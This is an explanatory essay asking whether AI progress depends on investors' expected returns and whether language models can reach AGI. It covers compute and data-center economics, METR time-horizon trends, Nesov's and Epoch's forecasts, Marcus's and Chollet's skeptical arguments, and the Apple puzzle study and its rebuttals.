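# AI progress, commercial returns, and the skeptical case against language models as a path to AGI

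## The two questions and the terms they need

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the companies that build these models have spent fast-growing sums on chips and data centers. Over the same period, the models have gone from finishing programming tasks that take a person half a minute to ones that take most of a day or longer. Some of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches humans across most cognitive work.

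Arguments about whether AI progress can continue often mix two questions. The funding question is whether the pace of progress depends on spending that must eventually pay for itself. The method question is whether language models have a ceiling below AGI, regardless of spending. The funding-dependence view is that the present pace needs fast-growing spending, which investors will sustain only if returns appear. LLM skeptics think that even much larger versions of current language models will not reach AGI without a different method. The continuation view, which conflicts with both, is that systems built on language models will keep improving until they reach AGI or build a system that does.

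A person can hold either worry without the other. Suppose each doubling of computing power multiplies capability by the same factor, with no upper limit. Progress would still slow if investors lost patience, even though nothing was wrong with the method. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out a model of this kind. Now suppose instead that a company sells coding assistants at a large profit and can buy all the chips it wants, but its models never learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of doing it, as a new employee would. The method would then be the obstacle. Both obstacles could apply at once, if developers must keep multiplying their budgets to get gains from an approach that levels off anyway. Or neither could apply, because researchers keep finding cheap improvements to the same kind of model. There is some evidence for this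 last possibility. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the year's gains on hard mathematics and science tests came largely without larger training runs, although training runs are only one of a developer's expenses.

### How a model is made and what compute pays for

Pretraining comes first and has traditionally taken most of the computation. Engineers feed the network a very large body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of such predictions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

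Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely in future attempts. Often another program checks for success by comparing the answer with a known one or running tests on the code. According to Bengio and colleagues, by October 2025 every major general-purpose model had been trained this way to improve its reasoning. The technique suits coding and mathematics because the results are easy to check. It is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

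Inference means using the finished model. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and a reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so a hard question can cost far more to answer than an easy one. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time a customer asks a question.

"Compute" covers the arithmetic in all of this. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications of two numbers, and the basic accounting is short:

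training compute = spending on training × operations per dollar

Even this simple step is imprecise in practice. Whitfill and colleagues convert OpenAI's spending into operations, but they concede that this requires guessing which chips the company used, at what price, and how fully it used them.

Better methods and data produce more capability from the same amount of compute. Researchers usually express this as a multiplier, A, on training compute, C. The product AC is "effective compute", and capability Y is some function of it: Y = F(AC). Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A grows about 3.5-fold a year. If a developer doubled its training budget in a year while operations per dollar rose by 30 percent, its training compute would grow 2.6-fold and its effective compute about 9-fold. If it kept its budget flat instead, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold.

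That arithmetic probably understates the importance of money, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also use compute. The funding question depends largely on whether the main input to new ideas is experimental compute or clever people (or clever models). If it is compute, a frozen budget would eventually lower the 3.5 as well; otherwise it might not.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, report that the computing capacity the AI industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. Companies use this capacity for inference and experiments as well as training, so training runs may not grow at the same rate.

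### What counts as a commercial return

The claim that AI "is not earning returns" may be about revenue, profit, or the future profit investors expect, and these can move in opposite directions. Revenue is what customers pay. AI companies often quote it as a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, not the revenue booked over a full year. Profit is what remains after the costs of inference, staff, training and chip depreciation, so a company can multiply its revenue while its losses grow.

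Investors' expectation of future profit governs the spending, and the reason is timing. A company has to commit to a data center well before anyone can buy the services of the models it will train there. At the moment of decision the relevant revenue does not exist. What an investor can do is compare the cost today with the sum of the profits she expects in later years, each discounted for the wait and the risk:

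build if cost < Σ expected profit in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t

Suppose investors expect a data center that costs $10 billion to yield $4 billion a year for four years. At a discount rate r of 10 percent, that income is worth about $12.7 billion today, so they will fund it. If they lower the forecast to $3 billion a year, the income is worth about $9.5 billion and they won't, even though no customer has left and this year's accounts are unchanged. Investors use present revenue and profit mainly as evidence about the later years.

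The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers (chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), have some protection from this because they can pay for data centers with profits from older businesses. A developer without such a business depends much more on outsiders' confidence. Even so, a hyperscaler's managers and shareholders face the same comparison.

Beliefs about capability directly affect those expectations. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and data centers in the hope of keeping one capability curve rising. It also repeats a quip that this curve is holding up the global stock market, though it admits this may be a slight exaggeration. The two questions are logically separate, but they are connected in practice because investors would stop paying for the method if they became convinced it had a low ceiling.

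### Which AGI

Whether language models can lead to AGI depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By that standard, a system that excels at a thousand tasks after extensive training on each may not be very intelligent.

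Forecasters need criteria they can score. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practiced forecasters, set a demanding standard that requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs two questions. One asks about a "weakly general" system, which must complete a few fairly narrow tasks, including passing a conversation test and learning an old Atari game from limited play. The other asks about the "first general AI system", which must do considerably more, including using a robot to assemble a model car.

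A system might do software development, accounting and legal drafting better than most people in those jobs, but only after heavy training on each, and be unable to do physical work. It might well meet OpenAI's definition, depending on how much physical work one counts. It fails Chollet's because it needs so much training. It fails the Forecasting Research Institute's if the top tenth of professionals still beat it in even one desk occupation, such as investigative journalism. Its inability to assemble a model car is enough to fail the harder Metaculus question. A skeptic using Chollet's definition and an executive using OpenAI's could therefore agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. OpenAI's definition also ties AGI to economic value, so large earnings from replacing human work would count as evidence of AGI under that definition but show very little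 under Chollet's.

### The trend in dispute

The curve that so occupies investors comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a logistic curve in which the odds of success fall as the human time t rises:

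log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b log t

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the success rate p is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that this measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can handle, not how long it can work unattended; agents usually finish several times faster than the humans did.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). After METR enlarged its set of tasks, *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the revision, put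 the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, gives four months. Starting from 12 hours, two years of growth would bring the horizon to about 130 hours (a little over three working weeks) if it doubles every seven months, and to 768 hours (more than four months of full-time work) if it doubles every four.

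The curve's most recent estimates are also its least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so little was left to set an upper bound on its ability. Cotra, who works at METR, nonetheless judged that by March her January forecasts, which had a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, already looked too conservative. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

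One statistical objection concerns the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the rise in those years probably required little improvement in ability. The same finding makes the later rise more impressive.

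METR's tasks also differ from most jobs in that they are self-contained and a program can score most of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes METR's attempt to test models on much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continued on some capabilities, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. Even so, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design within a year.

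Data from inside the companies show a similar gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's curve would give tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to the task, whereas an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. That still leaves a factor of three or four. The 80% threshold matters too, because it leaves out longer tasks that agents complete less reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Agents seem to do considerably worse on real work than on the benchmark, but a success rate that doubled in seven months is hard to read as a plateau.

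The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. A point on the scale has no meaning by itself, although Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set the record at 174, which Bogaart and colleagues place above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Since reasoning models arrived in mid-to-late 2024, the index has risen about twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that this speedup may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to verify. METR's horizons have the same limitation, so the agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it seems.

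The newest dispute is over why progress at Anthropic has accelerated further. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and reported on November 5 that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR called this number very uncertain and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Outsiders have offered other explanations. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in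 2024, before coding agents were good enough to explain it, and suspects that Anthropic got its gains from large-scale RL a year later. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to account for much of the faster pace, which would mean that investors paid for much of the acceleration.

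## The case that fast progress must be paid for by revenue

If higher spending drove much of the recent acceleration, the pace of future progress depends heavily on how long spending can keep rising. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, concluded that unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029, developers will need roughly two more decades to repeat the growth in training compute they achieved in six years.

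### What remains when budgets stop growing

Nesov compares the largest systems that developers use to train a single model, at two-year intervals. The last row is his extrapolation.

| Year | Chips | Operations per second | Cost | Training run it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10^18 | not given | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
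| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2028 | not specified | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |

Between 2022 and 2026 the speed of these systems rose about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. From 2024 to 2026 the cost of a system rose about 2.35-fold a year. Operations per dollar rose about 1.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the long-run rate. Multiplied together, these give 3.3-fold growth in speed a year, a little below the four-year average of 3.55 because speed grew faster in the first two years.

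Extending the cost trend gives:

2028: $25 billion × 2.35² ≈ $140 billion

2030: $140 billion × 2.35² ≈ $770 billion

Nesov calls the first sum borderline plausible. He thinks nobody will pay the second unless AI has by then crossed capability thresholds that make it far more valuable. If budgets level off at $140 billion, compute will grow only as it gets cheaper, at 1.4-fold a year. It would then double about every two years instead of every six or seven months. Compute grows about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take about 22.6 years (1.4^22.6 ≈ 2,000), until around 2050.

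Nesov does not particularly expect this to happen and says only that he cannot rule it out. It would happen only if reinforcement learning failed to produce broad new abilities and no other major advance arrived. The forecast is also about hardware, so better algorithms would still raise capability, though the supply of text for pretraining would run short at about the same time.

Readers of the post questioned several of the constants. One expected that competition would remove most of Nvidia's profit margin on AI chips, cutting the cost of a data center by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov accepts 60 percent as an upper bound, but only by assuming that 90 percent of the price of an H100 server is margin. A cut of that size buys about 2.5 times as much compute for the same money, but it happens only once. At a growth rate of 1.4-fold a year, it shortens the 22 years by less than three. According to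 a later comment in the same thread, Nvidia's margin is about a quarter of the cost of a data center, so removing it would shorten the period by less than one year. If prices fall before 2029, the extra compute arrives during the boom and the slowdown afterwards is sharper. Nvidia already faces some competition. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to the equivalent of two million H100s.

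The assumption that budgets stay frozen for two decades is easier to attack. Nesov himself points out that the largest telecom projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, whereas 25 years later a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion a year. If the leading AI company of 2050 can likewise spend three times $140 billion a year, and puts two years' budget into one system, that system would cost $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure. The extra money is worth about five years of hardware progress, so Nesov moved his date to 2045. A commenter who started from the supply of chips reached nearly the same growth rate, about 1.56-fold a year, by combining 1.3-fold from higher output with 1.2-fold from better chips. Nesov expects a painful slump in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base.

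An objection in the other direction is that chip designers pay for research out of chip sales, so if sales stop growing, operations per dollar may also improve more slowly. Nesov answers that spending on this scale has not visibly driven past gains in efficiency, and he treats 1.4-fold a year as a historical starting point to adjust from. The rate matters a great deal, because at 1.2-fold a year the same 2,000-fold increase would take about 42 years. The corrections that favor faster growth are smaller, and even with them compute grows about a third as fast, in doublings per year, as from 2022 to 2028.

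The discussion under Nesov's post offers two reference points for how much revenue AI could earn. Judging by today's technology giants, a company selling something mildly useful to everyone in the world can earn on the order of $100 billion a year. That might support a $200 billion project every two years, enough for 5 gigawatts of data centers with the newest chips, but not trillion-dollar budgets. If AI can do a large share of people's jobs, the relevant market is instead some part of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars. Another commenter objected that such estimates are very speculative, and that investors can see what existing data centers earn before they pay for new ones.

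### Investing in stages

Epoch AI bases a forecast on investors' habit of waiting. Even investors who firmly believe that more compute produces better AI would not buy it all at once, because they are unsure how much it will earn. In the economic model GATE, the optimal policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a prediction Epoch calls dubious. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

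Take an investor who could expand a $1 billion computing cluster a thousandfold, either in one order or in tenfold steps. If the returns disappoint at $10 billion, the investor who goes step by step has lost about $10 billion, and the other has lost about $1 trillion. The cautious investor pays for this protection in time, since at every step she must wait until a new model reaches customers. Epoch calls the interval between planning a model and deploying it the lead time. It estimates that the lead time grows with the size of the investment because the main obstacle changes:

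| Main constraint | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

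Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 A100 chips to a research cluster. The machines for a chip factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers must then install them and bring production up to an acceptable quality. Across the whole range of investment sizes, each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time.

When Epoch wrote in 2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times move the date to about 2035. The delay is five years, even though growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps, because the added lead times accumulate. Each 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so each round of investment takes about four months longer than the one before. About five rounds that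 would have taken a year each therefore take about ten years in all.

Because the increments add up, the result is sensitive to their size, which Epoch is not very sure of. In the same analysis, Epoch puts the increment at about a year in one place and eight months in another, and accepts that four months is plausible. At four months, the total delay would be less than two years.

The argument also applies to a developer's whole stock of compute. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for a year or two if developers moved chips from other work. The top developers can also grow temporarily by taking over some of the large amount of AI compute that other companies still use, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the world total this way. Once their share is large, their growth will depend on total production, and the industry is already spending nearly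 $1 trillion a year.

Lead times can also protect progress from a short panic. Benjamin Todd points out that companies ordered next year's data centers some time ago, so a cut in spending today might not reduce compute for a couple of years. By then, new advances might have brought investors back. Todd was answering a reader who thought that a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. The reader partly changed their mind, and now thought a downward spiral of lower investment and weaker models was less likely. Todd agrees that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. He also notes that share prices can crash without an equal fall in spending, although this is less certain now that companies borrow more of the money.

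Builders have shortened some lead times. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that the first two buildings of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, the fastest time Cleanview had measured. Whole campuses take longer, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) gives a median for sites so far of two to two and a half years from land clearing to one gigawatt. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, warns that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data center. The two to three years in Epoch's table therefore still holds, despite the faster times for single buildings.

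Competition between companies is a better reason to doubt the model. According to Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, a company with no competitors would build slowly and take in its AI revenue before building more. A company that fears losing the market may order the next data center before the last one has earned anything. Epoch AI also concedes that investors might learn to predict returns from benchmarks, or from scaling laws for economic output, without waiting for deployment. Chip factories would still take about as long to build in either case.

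### What investors think they are buying

Staged investment does not show what return investors are waiting for. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 LessWrong post, infers from company valuations that markets expected AI to be about as transformative as the search engine. OpenAI was then valued at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, a startup that intends to sell nothing before it builds superintelligence, at $32 billion. If the three had similar chances of building AGI, something else must explain why OpenAI was worth eight times as much as Safe Superintelligence, such as a bet that OpenAI's consumer brand would make it the next Google or Meta. The post also argues that Nvidia's $2.5 trillion valuation would make little sense if investors expected AI to take over chip design.

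The prices are harder to interpret than the post suggests. The post assumes AGI would be worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars. At $100 trillion, a price of $32 billion implies odds of about one in 3,000. Investors may have thought AGI was that unlikely, or they may have expected competitors, customers or governments to take nearly all the value, which is compatible with AGI arriving soon.

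The post's other claim, which does not depend on reading prices correctly, is that investors who tolerate losses in a boom will demand profits in a recession. AI companies would then shift people and chips from automating AI research, which pays off only if it leads to AGI, to advertising, customer service and the slow work of fitting AI into other firms. The post predicted such a turn within 12 to 18 months. It was written partly to dispute *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence in which data center investment reaches half a trillion dollars a year by about spring 2026. Actual spending has been at least of that order. Bogaart and colleagues put hyperscalers' capital expenditure at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, although not all of it goes to AI.

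Commenters on the post suggested that the money could come from the hyperscalers' older businesses and from governments. They argued that Google had just caught up with OpenAI, that Microsoft and Amazon could fund OpenAI and Anthropic through a slump, and that the American and Chinese governments might pay to avoid losing to each other. Large companies already support much of the industry. The five largest AI data centers by compute in Epoch AI's ranking belong to SpaceXAI (the merged SpaceX and xAI), Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, not to OpenAI or Anthropic. But an owner that buys chips for a tenant still needs the tenant to pay, so profits from other businesses mostly delay the need for AI revenue. It is only a guess that governments would provide funding on this scale under pressure.

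David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital sets the required return much higher. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (October 2025), he wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments companies were proposing for the next decade, with talk of 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centers. He compared a market-implied probability of AGI, inferred from the spending, with a science-implied probability, based on what researchers believe. He thought the first was rising while the second was falling, since GPT-5 had been only an incremental advance and prominent researchers were pushing back their dates for AGI. He added that the boom may delay AGI by drawing doctoral students into companies that work on one-to-three-year horizons and favor a single approach.

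A rough calculation can test Cahn's claim. The Abilene campus cost about $38 billion per gigawatt by Epoch's estimate, so 100 gigawatts would cost about $3.8 trillion. If the equipment lasts four years and investors want 10 percent a year, it must return about $1.2 trillion annually after running costs. One of Cahn's readers replied that AI agents well short of AGI could create more than that. A 3 percent rise in the world's $110 trillion output, plus a 1 percent saving on $55 trillion of wages, would be worth almost $3.9 trillion a year. The reader's percentages are arbitrary, as he acknowledges, and the gain would go to the whole economy. AI suppliers would have to keep nearly a third of it as profit to provide the required return. On these numbers AGI is not strictly necessary, but an ordinary software business would fall far short. At 250 gigawatts the required profit rises to about $3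 trillion a year, which makes Cahn's claim much harder to reject.

Technology analyst Benedict Evans replies that generative AI can be worth the money by changing advertising, search and software, even if one doesn't believe in AGI. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, reports that Evans compares AI spending with that of the oil and gas industry, about $600 billion a year. The hyperscalers have since passed that figure, with Bogaart and colleagues projecting $770 billion for 2026. Landymore also quotes Turing Award-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who warns that a financial crash could follow if an unforeseen technical obstacle stalls progress, though he considers a stall unlikely.

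Cahn's scientific argument has held up less well than his financial one. Progress sped up after he wrote, so disappointing models are no longer a reason to think that spending and science are diverging. His 100 gigawatts would still need just as large a return.

### The 2025 projections against the sites of late 2026

Nesov's 2026 system now exists as the Abilene campus, which Oracle equips and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the last two of its eight buildings began operating around November 1, 29 months after land clearing started. The campus has roughly 400,000 chips, at the bottom of Nesov's range. Together they are equivalent to 1.02 million H100s and can perform about 1.0 × 10^21 operations per second at the precision Nesov uses, which is within 10 percent of his figure.

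The estimated cost was $31.2 billion, above his $22–28 billion. If that estimate is right, costs grew 2.6-fold a year from 2024, and an on-trend system in 2028 would cost over $200 billion. But Epoch's estimates in *AI data centers updates* (2026) also work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt for sites that use Amazon's and Google's chips. Epoch appears to have applied a standard rate to each site's power, so its estimates are weak evidence of an overrun and cannot show whether competition is reducing chip prices.

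Single-site growth also matches Nesov's trend. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data center rose 3.3-fold a year from August 2024, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 5.1. Epoch expected no site much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to trend once two very large campuses, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, opened. In late October 2026, Epoch cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, which makes a full return less likely. Cahn predicted in *AI in 2026* that many data centers would fall behind schedule that year. Abilene hardly fell behind Epoch's projection from earlier in the year, which was for completion in the third quarter.

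The gap is larger in 2028, when Nesov's trend calls for a system of about 5 gigawatts. In the comments, he already thought 2 gigawatts more likely that year, with 5-gigawatt systems arriving between 2029 and 2031. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.26 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. With chips as efficient as those Epoch expects at Hyperion, it would supply about 5 million H100-equivalents, a third of what Nesov's 2028 system needs. A campus takes two years or more to reach its first gigawatt, so developers have little time to close the gap with a new site.

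Long construction times and competing uses for chips explain this shortfall better than a limit on funding does. Nesov's $140 billion system would cost less than a fifth of what the hyperscalers are projected to spend in 2026, and the industry's total compute still grew 2.6-fold in the year to November, according to Epoch AI. Companies are spreading the money over many sites, and much of the compute serves customers. Nesov's limit applies to sums that nobody has yet had to raise. A single system in 2030 would cost $770 billion, as much as all the hyperscalers together are on course to spend on everything in 2026. Developers could also avoid the limits of a single site by training one model across several linked campuses, but Epoch AI says they have so far demonstrated this only below the largest scale.

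## The case that language models do not generalize

Even if developers can fund trillion-dollar systems, they will still be betting that larger models of the same kind will also be more general. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of that bet, has argued since 1998 that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but break down on cases that don't. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a move away from the training data.

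One of Marcus's early experiments shows how this can happen. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. The network could then copy even numbers it had never seen, but given 1111 it typically answered 1110. Training had adjusted the connections to each output digit separately, and the last digit had always been 0. A person who sees that the output always equals the input can copy odd numbers too.

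If Marcus is right, scaling up an LLM makes more of the world resemble what it has already seen in training, but doesn't give it the underlying rules. Such a model would look general in most conversations but fail on some easy problem that few people had written about. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus accuses those who think AGI is already here of confusing high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility.

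He proposes neurosymbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. A system that stored the rule "output = x" would copy odd numbers as easily as even ones, because x can stand for any number. He also wants them to keep a world model, an explicit record of what exists in a situation and how it changes. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes his view as a call to combine learned representations with systematic compositional structure (parts that combine by rule), which purely data-driven methods struggle to do.

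### Apple's puzzles

Marcus found support in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be together, and restacking blocks. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding pieces without changing the rules. They ran 25 attempts at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

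On the easiest versions, models without extra reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but on harder versions the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the best models struggled with seven disks and almost never solved eight. Near the difficulty where they failed completely, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. The researchers suggested this was because larger river crossings are rare on the web. Of their results, this one fits Marcus's argument best. After the paper appeared, the blog Daily Planet quoted his conclusion that "anyone expecting the current paradigm to be close to AGI is delusional".

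Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Claude Opus as a co-author. He later described the paper as a joke that got out of hand, but two of its objections were serious. The river crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. And the Tower of Hanoi needs 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, so a full list of moves soon exceeds what a model can output. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models he tried wrote one correctly.

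The objection about length explains only some of the failures. Assuming roughly ten tokens a move, 15 disks need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the Apple team allowed, but eight disks need only about 2,600. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests with these problems in mind in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when allowed to solve the tower in stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk tower, which takes over a million moves, without an error. Their system made several separate language model calls for each move, included the strategy in each call, and chose the move by a vote among the answers.

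The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was therefore real, but it is weak evidence that the models lacked the rule. A model that can write a correct program for any number of disks has the rule in a usable form, but it could not carry out hundreds of steps without an error. Many people would also lose track at eight disks, as Marcus has acknowledged. The failures on the river crossings, which had looked like the clearest case of distribution shift, were mostly due to a flaw in the test.

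### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet's objection to language models follows from his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* as efficiency in acquiring skills, as opposed to skill itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, quotes him as calling intelligence a process and skill its output. Without the weights and sums of the full formula, the measure for systems that reach the same level of skill is roughly:

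intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knew before it started, experience is how much practice it got, and generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from that practice. If a person reaches a certain strength at chess after 500 games and a program reaches it after 50 million, they are equally skilled, but by this measure the person is far more intelligent.

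Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, tries to hold priors and practice down. Its tasks assume only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a much smaller example than most real ones, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colors:

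```
Example 1       Example 2       Test

0 2 0   0 2 0   0 0 0   0 0 0   3 0 0   ? ? ?
0 0 0 → 0 2 0   5 0 0 → 5 0 0   0 0 7 → ? ? ?
0 0 0   0 2 0   0 0 0   5 0 0   0 0 0   ? ? ?
```

The first example might mean "fill the whole column". In the second, the cell above the 5 stays empty, which rules that out and leaves "extend each colored cell down to the bottom edge". So the answer is 3 0 0, then 3 0 7, then 3 0 7. The solver has to see that the colors don't matter and that the rule works for two cells at once, which neither example shows.

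Critics doubt that puzzles like this measure general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may define AGI so tightly around one class of puzzle that it measures only aptitude for those puzzles. A system could surpass educated adults in most fields of knowledge and still do badly on ARC, or it might master ARC and little else.

### Why there are three versions

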